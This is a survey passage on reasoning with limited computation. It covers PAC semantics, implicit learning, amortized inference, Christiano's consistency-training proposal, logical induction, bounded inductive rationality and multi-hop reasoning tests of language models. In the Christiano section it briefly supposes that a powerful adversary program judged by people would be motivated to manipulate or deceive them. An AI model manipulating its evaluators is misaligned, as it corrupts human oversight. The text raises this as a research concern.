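If an agent accepts a statement because it held in all 1,843 stored cases, it has good evidence that the statement holds at least 99% of the time, but not that it always does. Leslie Valiant developed a logic for such statements in *Robust logics* (2000). A statement is $(1-\varepsilon)$-valid if it is true with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in a case drawn from the agent's world. This standard is called PAC semantics, after "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" refers to the exceptions that $\varepsilon$ allows, and "probably" to the chance $\delta$ that the sample was misleading.

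Deduction still works under this standard, but the risks from the premises again add up. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (Valiant, 2026) gives the example of rules that are each 90% accurate. A conclusion chained from two such rules is right at least 80% of the time, as long as the distribution of cases stays reasonably stable. Valiant wants to give language models this kind of guarantee by adding labels to their text that show who did what to whom. A model could then learn, for instance, that people take revenge on those who insult someone they like. In the simplest version, the labels mark who takes revenge and who suffers it, but not which avenger goes with which victim.

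Juba uses an aviary to show how written rules and observation can complement each other. An agent knows that all the birds fly except penguins, and that penguins eat fish. At feeding time it sees that most of the birds don't eat fish, so it can conclude that most of them fly. The rules don't give the number of penguins, and the agent hasn't seen any bird fly.

Juba's method takes one observed bird at a time, adds what the agent saw to the rules, and tries to prove that this bird flies. The proof succeeds for a bird that refuses fish and fails for one that eats it or was out of sight. The agent accepts "the birds fly" if at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the attempts fail. With a safety margin of $\gamma$ on either side, it needs

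$$m = \frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

observations. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$ this is 922 birds, and the agent accepts if no more than 92 attempts fail. If fewer than 85% of the birds fly, it will reject the statement with 99% probability. If at least 95% of the birds visibly refuse fish, it will accept with the same probability. Between these two there is no guarantee.

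Juba calls this implicit learning because the agent never writes down "birds here don't eat fish" as a rule. One advantage is that the agent counts failures of the whole argument, not of each premise. Suppose an argument uses ten learned premises that each fail 5% of the time. If they all fail in the same 5% of cases, and the agent can observe that they hold in the other 95%, it will find a proof in that 95%, compared with the 50% guaranteed in the worst case.

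This method still relies on deduction, since it runs a proof search for every observation. Juba proves that learning adds little computation beyond these searches, so the whole process is fast whenever the search is. He keeps the search fast by limiting it to simple proofs, such as those that require the agent to hold only a few statements in memory at once. *Polynomial-Time Implicit Learnability in SMT*, by Mocanu, Belle and Juba, extends the approach to arithmetic, so that a smart house could combine rules about ventilation with incomplete sensor readings.

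### When the exceptions are out of sight

Khardon and Roth extended their framework to incomplete observations in 1999, but only for rules with a fixed maximum number of parts. An agent that can never see the exceptions to a rule has a problem no matter how it handles incomplete observations.

The islander has this problem if she stays home every windy morning. Ge and Juba prove more generally that if the way an agent observes its world always hides the exceptions to a statement, no amount of data can show whether the statement is always true or often false.

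They therefore assume that whenever a statement is false in a case, the agent sees the violation with probability at least $\eta$. A statement with exceptions in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases then produces a visible exception in at least a fraction $\eta\varepsilon$, and the sampling bound becomes

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\eta\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|Q|}{\delta}.$$

If the agent sees only one violation in ten, the million questions need 18,421 cases instead of 1,843. Ge and Juba prove that no method can avoid this dependence on $\eta$ in the worst case. At these settings, any method needs about 2,000 cases to certify a single statement, while the simple test needs 4,606.

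The agent cannot estimate $\eta$ from the same observations, because they don't include the violations it misses. But it can sometimes set $\eta$ to a known value. If the islander goes to the shop on one windy morning in ten, chosen at random, $\eta$ is 0.1. Suppose she wants 95% confidence that her rule fails on no more than 5% of windy mornings. If the mornings are independent and she never finds bread, she needs 600 windy mornings, which means about 60 trips to the shop.

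Ge and Juba's method can also return a proof that shows which premises came from the data. In their example, the agent knows that all squirrels live in trees, and every tree-dweller it has observed is grey, so it can derive that all squirrels are grey. However, the published algorithm first accepts any statement that no observation contradicts, so here it would stop before building the proof. Accepting such statements is safe only under the assumption about $\eta$. If nobody ever recorded an animal's species and colour together, the algorithm would also accept "all squirrels are purple". Juba's earlier method is more cautious because it requires premises that the agent has seen to be true.

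### Reusing past inferences

An agent that already has a good model of its world can also learn from its own reasoning. Cognitive scientists call this amortized inference, by analogy with spreading the price of a machine over everything it produces. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, describe it as doing computation up front so that many later questions can be answered quickly.

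Their method learns to reason backwards from observations to causes. Suppose there is a gale on 10% of mornings, and that the shelves are empty on 95% of mornings with a gale and 5% of mornings without one. If the shelves are empty, the probability of a gale is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 0.68.$$

An agent that often sees empty shelves can store the 68% and skip the calculation next time. In a winter when gales blow on 30% of mornings, the right answer is 89%, so the stored figure is wrong. A more flexible agent learns a function that takes the frequency of gales and returns approximately the right probability. A single function that covers many situations is usually a little less accurate than a fresh calculation for each. *Everything Is Prediction* calls this loss of accuracy the amortization gap.

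Gershman and Goodman (2014) argue in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* that people reuse inferences in this way. In their experiments, people answered a complex question faster if they had already answered a simpler one that formed part of it. Their answers to the simpler question also helped predict their answers to the complex one. We would expect both findings if people store partial results and build on them, including any mistakes.

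Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many questions the agent expects. Using the earlier notation, let $c$ be the extra effort of deduction per question, $r$ the accuracy of the shortcut and $L$ the loss from a wrong answer. If deduction is always right and learning the shortcut takes effort $U$, the shortcut pays for itself over $N$ questions when

$$N\,[c - (1-r)L] > U.$$

With the islander's ordinary figures of $c = 9$, $r = 0.95$ and $L = 60$, each use saves 6 minutes on average. If the learning takes five hours, the islander makes up that time after 50 questions. If $L$ is above 180, the islander never makes up the time spent learning.

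An agent can use both learned shortcuts and slower inference. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* suggests using a learned shortcut for a first answer and slower inference when the situation is new, the image is unclear, or accuracy is especially important. In *Hybrid predictive coding*, a model of perception, the slow process improves the fast process's guess, and the fast process then learns from the result. In a stable environment, the fast guesses become accurate enough to need little correction.

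The training examples come from the agent's model, though, so the shortcut repeats the model's mistakes, such as the ferry program's omission of the shop's oven. If the agent instead stored observed mornings, as in Learning to Reason, its examples would at least include some with both bread and a gale.

### Rare exceptions and changing worlds

The sampling guarantee gives little protection against rare disasters. Suppose the shop's rolls contain nuts on one day in 10,000. An agent with 1,843 stored days has an 83% chance of having stored no such day, in which case it would tell a visitor with a severe allergy that the rolls never contain nuts. To rule out exceptions this rare for a million questions, it would need 184,207 days, or about 500 years. A baker who knows what goes into the dough can give a better answer in a minute. When exceptions are rare but very harmful, an agent therefore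 needs to deduce answers from reliable rules or search deliberately for the exceptions.

The Learning to Reason guarantee covers every fair query in $Q$, so it still holds if visitors start to ask about different things, but it can weaken if changes in the world make some cases more or less common. If a statement held in 99% of cases when the agent learned it, and the probability of any set of cases has since changed by at most 10 percentage points, the statement is now guaranteed to hold in only 89% of cases. The agent can't tell from its old cases how large the change has been.

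An amortized shortcut also depends on the query distribution, which is how often each kind of question comes up. The agent trains the shortcut to do well on average, so it may do poorly on questions that were rare in training. If those questions become common, its accuracy can fall sharply even though the world hasn't changed. Researchers look for this failure when they test whether language models rely on shortcuts.

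### Statements too hard to check

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raises a more basic difficulty in Arbital's *Learning and logic*. One way to teach a system to judge logical statements is to show it many, ask whether each is true, and correct its mistakes. But the trainer can only correct answers to statements simple enough to check. The system would then have to apply what it had learned to much harder statements, and nobody could tell whether its answers were right.

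Christiano thinks this might work for a simple function such as multiplication. But judging arbitrary logical statements draws on many different abilities, and he would not be surprised if systems that did well on easy statements went badly wrong on hard ones. Training on people's best guesses about the hard statements doesn't solve the problem, because the system would learn to predict the guesses.

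Stored cases don't help with mathematical statements. The sampling method requires the agent to check whether a statement is true in each case, which is easy for statements about gales and bread. But a mathematical statement is either true in every possible case or false in every one, so checking it in one case is as hard as settling it.

Christiano's tentative proposal is to train a system on consistency instead of correct answers. One program, P, assigns probabilities to statements, and another, A, tries to catch it in an inconsistency. A can make four kinds of challenge:

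| What A presents | What P's probabilities must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two statements | The first is as probable as "both" plus "the first but not the second" | If "bread" has 50%, "bread and a gale" and "bread and no gale" must add up to 50% |
| A general statement and an instance of it | Adding the instance changes nothing | "Every ferry stops in a gale" is as probable as "every ferry stops in a gale, and so does this one" |
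| Two obviously equivalent statements | They are equally probable | "Bread and milk" is as probable as "milk and bread" |
| An observed fact | Its probability is 1 | Someone has seen the empty shelves |

P's penalty depends on how far its probabilities are from the nearest consistent ones, and A gets a corresponding reward. Nobody has to know whether the statements are true. If A used only the last kind of challenge, this would be ordinary training on known answers. With the other kinds, A can take P through a long computation one step at a time, so P can avoid penalties only by getting the final result right.

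These four checks are enough in principle, because a P that passed all of them would have probabilities that match some distribution over the possible cases consistent with what it has observed. A can also use forms of reasoning that aren't on the list. Suppose P is confident that a property holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for a number it also holds for the next, but doubts that it holds for 1,000,000. A can ask about 500,000, then about the midpoint of whichever half contains the drop in confidence, and so on. After about 20 questions, A finds two neighbouring numbers that P treats differently, which conflicts with P's own general belief. The difference may be very small, but Christiano thinks a cleverer strategy would limit how much smaller the inconsistency gets.

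Not every good argument can become a challenge like this. P may have strong statistical reasons to believe something, yet face no penalty for ignoring them if the result is still logically consistent. People could judge the challenges, or we could train a judge on their evaluations, but a powerful A would then have an incentive to manipulate or deceive those people.

Christiano considers relevance the most important problem and writes that without a solution, "the whole thing is useless". P can never remove every inconsistency, and even logical induction, a theoretical method for assigning such probabilities, becomes consistent only in the limit. A will therefore always find something to challenge, and P will become consistent only on the kinds of questions that A tends to ask. If the programs' users want to know about bread, A might challenge only inconsistencies about the school timetable.

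He considers rewarding A for questions that P treats as correlated with the one that matters, or training a third program to estimate relevance, but finds no principled reason to expect either to work. A preference for short statements would help P find simple arguments, but many of those would be irrelevant too. Copying the questions that users ask would not be enough either. A visitor who wants bread may never ask about the ferry, even though the answer about bread depends on it.

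Juba's *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning* (2019) has a way to choose what is relevant, though in a much narrower setting. The agent searches for a proof of the statement in question and learns only the premises that the proof needs. The ferry would come up because the search for a proof about bread leads to it. But the agent can test those premises against observed cases, which it cannot do with the statements that worry Christiano.

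## Probabilities for statements not yet proved

An agent can't test a mathematical statement against its stored cases, but it may still have to make a decision that depends on one. Suppose someone offers a choice between 60 cents and a ticket that pays a dollar if the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π is a 1. The digit has a definite value, but no computer could calculate it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses this choice to show where Bayesian decision theory fails limited agents. As with Savage's bet on π, the theory's only recommendation is to compute the digit. Most people would take the 60 cents, because they would give the digit an even chance of being a 1, which makes the ticket worth 50 cents.

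It is harder to say why an even chance is reasonable. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to be unsure what a known program will output. Someone may not know the input, perhaps because it depended on a coin toss, and then only observation will help. Or she may know the input but not have had time to work out the output, and then thinking is enough. Ordinary probability theory can represent only the first kind.

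MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, recalls an example from Kurt Gödel. There always seems to be at least one nonzero digit between the $n$th and the $n^2$th decimal digits of π. Gödel said that the probability of this claim approaches 1 as one checks it for larger $n$. The logician George Boolos asked how far one would have to check before the probability passed 0.999.

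If the digits behaved like random ones, $n = 2$ would be far enough. Five digits lie between the third and the ninth, so the chance that they are all 0 is 1 in 100,000, and the chances for larger $n$ are far smaller. But the digits of π aren't random, and this calculation doesn't explain why an agent may treat them as if they were.

### Early proposals

Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. In 1977 he wrote about "dynamic" probabilities, which change as an agent thinks, without any new observation. For instance, a chess program's estimate of its chance of winning changes as it searches further, although the position stays the same. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that such estimates can't be expected to follow the laws of probability, because following them takes computation.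 Two equivalent sentences should have the same probability, but the agent must discover that they are equivalent before it can make their probabilities match.

In 1967 Ian Hacking relaxed the Bayesian rules to fit what a person has worked out so far. She has to be at least as confident of B as of A only once she knows that A implies B. In Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal, the agent considers a limited stock of sentences, and its probabilities need to respect only the logical connections among them that it has the resources to establish. Elga and Rayo count both among those who saw that a limited agent still needs some coherence requirement.

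Rules like these specify when an agent should revise its probabilities but put few constraints on the initial probabilities. Someone who hasn't computed the far digit of π could be 2% or 98% confident that it is a 1 without violating any implication she has proved.

The betting argument for coherence needs a similar revision, because any agent that isn't logically omniscient can lose to a bookmaker who knows more logic. Hacking and the philosopher Ellery Eells called for a weaker requirement, and Garrabrant and colleagues provide one by limiting the bookmaker's computing power as well.

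### A market in sentences

Logical induction treats an agent's beliefs as prices. Each day the agent publishes a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%.

The agent also has access to a growing list of proved theorems. On day $n$, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ symbols.

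The traders are programs that try to make money by trading at the agent's prices. On day $n$, a trader uses all the prices so far to calculate how many shares to buy or sell. It can use any method whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

Many shares will not have paid out by a given day, and some never will. The definition therefore values a trader's holdings in every world that the theorems so far allow, where a world is like a row of a truth table that covers every sentence. Let $T_i$ be the shares and cash that the trader gains or gives up on day $i$, and $D_n$ the list of theorems on day $n$. The trader exploits the prices if the set of values

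$$\{\,W(T_1 + \dots + T_n) : n \ge 1,\ W \text{ a world consistent with } D_n\,\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader's possible losses stay within some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without end. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the sentence joins the list on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day can lose at most $4.50 by day 9. From day 10 on, each new share guarantees it a profit of 50 cents, so it exploits the prices.

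A trader can also profit without knowing whether a sentence is true. If a sentence costs 30 cents and its denial 40, the trader can buy both for 70 cents and hold a pair worth a dollar whether the sentence is true or false. Christiano's program A earns its reward in a similar way, by finding inconsistent numbers.

The same example shows why shares can't pay out only on proof. Some sentences can be neither proved nor disproved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid only for proofs would measure provability instead of truth. Shares in an undecidable sentence and in its denial would both be worthless, so their prices should add up to 0. Logical induction values the pair at a dollar in every world, which pushes the two prices towards a total of 1.

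### Finding prices that no trader can beat

The traders respond to today's prices, but the agent must account for their trades when it sets those prices. This circularity could cause trouble with a sentence such as "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." At any price below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy it, while at 50 cents or more it is false and they should sell. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would satisfy them.

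Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must make no trade at some price in between. As the days pass, the price of each day's version of this sentence approaches 50 cents.

The algorithm that sets the prices has three parts. The first gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that could exceed it. Since nobody knows in advance what budget a successful trader needs, the algorithm runs copies of each trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, and so on.

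The second part combines these copies into a single trading firm. It numbers the efficient traders and gives the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ a weight of $2^{-(k+b)}$. On day $n$ only the first $n$ traders take part. The weights shrink so fast that the whole firm can never lose more than

$$\sum_{k \ge 1}\sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-(k+b)}\,b = 2$$

dollars. If any single trader could make unlimited money, so could the firm, because it copies that trader on a smaller scale.

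The third part looks for prices at which the firm has almost nothing to gain. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices would stay the same if we raised the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lowered the price of whatever it wants to sell. At those prices the firm buys only sentences that already cost a dollar and sells only those that cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world. The algorithm searches through possible prices until it finds some that limit the firm's gain on day $n$ to $2^{-n}$ dollars. The firm's total gain therefore stays below a dollar, so neither the firm nor any efficient trader can exploit the prices.

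### Patterns ahead of proofs

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many results from this one criterion, usually by showing that an efficient trader could exploit the prices if they kept going wrong in some way. For example, the price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it low and selling it high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for theorems, 0 for sentences that the theory can disprove, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences it can't decide.

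A method that only waited for proofs could also eventually assign probability 1 to theorems. Logical induction does better when the theorems follow a pattern. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes enormously longer for each larger input, and there is no general proof that its output is always one of these. For each input $n$, "the output for $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" is still a theorem, since running the program proves it. Another, efficient program can write out these statements in order, even though it couldn't prove them in the time available.

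Under the theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction, the price of the $n$th such statement on day $n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, however long the statement's proof is. If the price kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect a dollar. The trader would hold at most one unproved share at a time, so it would never risk more than a dollar.

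So the agent becomes nearly certain of each new instance but never certain that the pattern holds for all inputs. Gaifman suggested in 1964 that a good reasoner should approach certainty in a general statement as it sees every instance. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit.

The pattern can concern questions that no mechanical procedure can settle in general, such as whether a program will ever stop, which Turing proved undecidable. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) apply their method to an easily listed sequence of programs that never stop in a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. A logical inductor may always leave some chance that one of these programs will eventually stop, but its probability that the $n$th program will stop within any computable time limit approaches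 0 as $n$ grows.

Where there is no useful pattern, prices follow frequencies. Suppose that 10% of the digits in a sequence of very distant decimal digits of π are 7s, and that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an infinite subset with a different share of 7s. The price on day $n$ of the statement that the $n$th digit in this sequence is a 7 then approaches 10 cents as $n$ grows. This gives some justification for assigning an even chance to a distant binary digit, because an efficient trader could profit if the price stayed higher or lower.

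The agent's probabilities also come to reflect logical relations among unproved statements. If exactly three statements in each group of seven are true, the seven probabilities will eventually add up to about 3, even while the agent doesn't know which three are true.

Reasonable probabilities can look badly calibrated for long periods. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine successive blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on statements, where the statements in each block are all true or all false depending on whether a distant digit of π is even. If nobody can predict the digit, 50% is the right probability for every statement in the block. The agent may therefore assign 50% to a billion consecutive statements that all turn out to be true. When many cases depend on the same unknown fact, a long run of errors in one direction is only weak evidence of bad reasoning.

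Each successful trader contributes something like an association, linking statements of a certain form to a probability without a proof in each case. Its influence depends on its record, not on how little effort it takes, as in Bisquert and colleagues' model. When a proof settles a statement, the share becomes worth a dollar or nothing, and a trader that relied on a pattern that failed loses part of its budget.

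When the theory can prove or disprove a sentence, the probability assigned to it substitutes for a derivation that takes a lot of computation, and that derivation will eventually check it. When the sentence is undecidable, the probability substitutes for a missing premise, so no proof will ever check it.

### What a logical inductor costs

The algorithm is too slow to be practical, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". As they describe it, the algorithm keeps a trader within its budget by calculating the trader's possible losses in every world consistent with the theorems proved so far. If the trader has shares in 100 unrelated sentences, the algorithm must check $2^{100}$ cases, as many as in the truth table that no computer could finish.

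There is also no computable formula for how long the prices will take, in general, to become accurate. Suppose there were one that gave, for each provable sentence and each level below a dollar, a day after which the sentence's price would always stay above that level. We could then test any sentence by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a level that its price falls below after the day the formula gives. One search would always succeed, since the price of an unprovable sentence settles below a dollar. This would give us a mechanical test for provability, and Church and Turing showed that no such test exists.

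The guarantees also don't apply to any particular day. If someone set every price to 0 on day 23, the agent would still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of mistakes can't violate the criterion. Real agents have only finitely many days, so the criterion alone doesn't rule out any beliefs on those days. By contrast, the sampling bounds for Learning to Reason give a number of cases that is enough for a given accuracy. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* lists the lack of useful estimates of the computation required as one of the main gaps in the theory.

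Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend their logical induction algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which uses every computable hypothesis about a series of observations and gives more weight to simpler ones. Nobody can run Solomonoff's method exactly, but machine learning often uses its basic idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues hope logical induction will inspire practical methods too. The comparison supports logical induction as a standard for good reasoning with unlimited time, but an agent with a deadline needs a different method.

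An agent also can't direct a logical inductor to the question it needs to answer. If the shopkeeper wants to know whether 43 boxes of 47 rolls are enough, the algorithm has no mechanism for working on that product first.

### From prices to choices

Oesterheld and colleagues report that an agent can't just use these prices to calculate which action has the highest expected utility, because it also needs beliefs about actions it doesn't take. If the islander never goes to the shop on windy mornings, bets about what she would have found there never pay out, so no trader gains by correcting their prices. Occasional random choices would solve this, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require them.

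The theory of bounded inductive rationality deals with choices directly, without using probabilities. The agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates that option's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then learns the reward of that option only. It also has a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a promised reward.

The agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must also keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from these tests falls further and further below the total predicted.

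Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment and a ticket that pays 1 if a new, distant binary digit of π is a 1. The sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. The sure payment always delivers the promised amount, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis and must eventually estimate its reward to be at least the sure payment.

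A second hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, tests of this hypothesis earn 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least 0.5 when the sure payment is 0.3, and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6. Since the agent can't overestimate on average, it must earn these amounts, which requires choosing the ticket in the first case and the payment in the second. It averages 0.55, compared with 0.45 for always taking the payment and 0.5 for always taking the ticket.

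The theory also handles a case where omniscience leads to a contradiction. An agent can take a sure payment of 0.5 or open a box that contains 1 if the agent's program chooses the payment, and nothing otherwise. An omniscient agent would know its choice in advance. If it was going to take the payment, it would know that the box was full and should open it. If it was going to open the box, it would know that the box was empty and should take the payment. A bounded inductive agent learns from experience that opening the box yields nothing, and almost always takes the 0.5.

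Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and can't bid more than it holds. The highest bidder decides the agent's choice, pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their money, but every hypothesis gets a small allowance each round so that it can bid again. In round $n$, hypothesis $i$ might receive $1/(n i^2)$. The allowances in a round then add up to about $1.64/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows, but the total each hypothesis receives over time grows without limit.

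The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, so it needs far less than the logical induction algorithm if the hypotheses are simple. But it does need more time than its hypotheses in all but trivial cases, so it can't consider every strategy that takes as much computation as it uses itself.

This approach addresses the islander's problem of never finding out that the shop has bought an oven. If the hypothesis "go to the shop" keeps predicting a higher reward than she expects from staying at home, she has to go and look from time to time. But the tests can be dangerous. An agent could find out whether the rolls contain nuts by giving one to a visitor with a severe allergy and still meet the criterion, because the criterion depends on average rewards over an endless series of decisions, which a single disaster doesn't change.

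Like logical induction, the theory guarantees nothing about any particular decision. Oesterheld and colleagues say that it can't be used to work out what odds to accept on a mathematical conjecture, or how best to use ten hours of computing on a given problem. It also covers only the reward from the current choice, not the effects on later ones. They compare it with Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, which requires the designer to find the best program. That is usually very hard. The auction gives a general way to build an agent, but the agent is sure to behave sensibly only in the long run.

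### Scoring a whole family of questions

MacFie starts from a fixed computing budget instead of an endless series of days. He argues that asking for the best probability for a single mathematical statement under such a budget makes no sense, because the best answer is always the truth, and a program could print "true" or "false" without any computation. He would instead judge a method by how well it does on a family of questions, weighted by how often each comes up. This weighting is the query distribution, which also determines how useful a learned shortcut is.

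The judge can use a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, with "true" counted as 1 and "false" as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose someone asks whether various far decimal digits of π are 7s and mentions that all of them are odd. If the five odd digits are equally common, 20% of the statements are true. The average scores are then:

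| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always say 50% | 0.25 |
| Always say 10%, ignoring the hint | 0.17 |
| Always say 20% | 0.16 |
| Compute every digit | 0 |

Computing the digits would be best, but it exceeds the budget. Among methods that fit the budget and can't predict the digits, assigning a probability of 20% is best.

MacFie judges a method by its average performance because, in the worst case, any method that can't solve every question exactly could do no better than always answering 50%. He also leaves out undecidable statements, since nobody could settle a bet on them, whereas logical induction assigns them probabilities too.

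This standard can already be used to compare two real programs, which logical induction can't do. It also allows the best method to change when more computation is available. But it doesn't provide a way to find the best method. To avoid a regress about the resources needed to evaluate methods, MacFie assumes that whoever applies the standard can work out how well each method does.

A harder problem is that a single statement can belong to many families. Gödel's claim about the digits of π might belong with other claims about π, with general claims that have passed many tests, or with claims that famous logicians find plausible. Each family could give a different probability, so Boolos's question has no unique answer on MacFie's account. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger predicted that papers around 2100 would announce that a conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999. Such a figure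 would mean little unless the paper also identified the family of statements used to calculate it.

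## Associations, written reasoning and checked proofs in current AI systems

Researchers can also compare a language model's scores on a family of questions when it answers quickly and when it works step by step. A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce each token, it runs the text so far through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence. If it writes down an intermediate step, that step becomes part of the input for the next pass through the layers. Written steps, known as a chain of thought, give the model more computation but take more time and money.

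An experimenter can therefore forbid written steps, then allow them, and count the mistakes in each condition. In terms of the guess-or-deduce rule, this measures the accuracy $r$ of the quick answer, the accuracy $s$ of the slow one, and the extra resources $c$ that the slow one uses.

### Steps inside a quick answer

A model's layers may carry out several steps before the first token appears, so a quick answer isn't always a mere association. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives the example "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?" A model might recall that her husband is Justin Bieber, and then that his mother is Pattie Mallette. It might also get to Pattie Mallette without first identifying the husband, perhaps because the two women's names often occur together. The answer is the same, but the second route doesn't use the husband's identity, so if Hailey Bieber remarried,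 that wouldn't by itself change the answer.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a way to look for such middle steps in its model Claude. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of internal activity that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains that they averaged this effect over a thousand texts to separate a general readiness to say the word from its role in one particular sentence.

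They then gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its pattern became active partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. If Claude had linked webs directly with the number 8, the swap should not have changed the answer.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the most active of these patterns throughout the text. Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. A change can also affect one kind of processing and not the other when Claude works with a single passage. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as Claude processed a Spanish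 passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to.

The researchers acknowledge that their method is approximate and mostly finds concepts that a single token can express. Claude's internal steps also need not be sound. Claude presumably gets from web-spinning to spiders, and from spiders to the number 8, by learned links, and a chain of such links isn't guaranteed to give a correct answer even when each link usually works. The chain resembles deduction because the second step uses the result of the first.

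Models often fail to combine facts in this way. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* used two-step questions and left out those where the starting name and the final answer might have appeared together in the training text. The best models combined the two facts 80% of the time when the middle answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year.

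*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) excluded shortcuts more strictly by teaching models invented facts. The models could recall each fact perfectly, but without writing out their steps, they did no better than chance on questions that required combining two of them. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, so the failure isn't a general inability to take two steps.

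To answer a two-step question, a model's layers have to find the middle answer before they can use it in the second step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examined which words a trained model's internal state pointed to at each layer. By layer 5 it strongly indicated the middle answer, and the second step began from there. A model that identifies the middle answer much later may have too few layers left to use it.

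*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that after further training to correct a fact, a model can state the new fact but still use the old one in the second step of a longer question that has the fact as its middle step. The second step itself still worked. In one model, the researchers replaced only the internal representation of the middle answer, which raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%.

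### What current models solve without writing

Newer models can take more steps without writing them down. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. He chose questions where always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. He also avoided phrases like "17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right and 3.9% of the three-step ones. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%, but every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions.

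GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026, goes further. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, told it to answer immediately and confirmed that it used no reasoning tokens. Solving one group of questions involves identifying a capital city, finding the inventor its airport is named after, counting the letters in his surname, and naming the element with that atomic number. The questions differ only in how they identify the capital.

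| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with "the longest river flowing through Ulm" for the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

The answer is the same every time. Einstein's birthplace is well known, but Astra's accuracy fell from 62% to 20% when it had to recall that as well. Accuracy therefore seems to depend on the length of the chain, not only on whether the model knows each fact. Subramani doubts that Astra had memorised the answers, because he had invented many of the questions. His experiment was informal. He wrote 24 prompts, ran each one between 20 and 50 times, and did not look inside the model to see which steps it took.

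*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* covers 37 sets of tasks. The table gives accuracy without written steps on six of them.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
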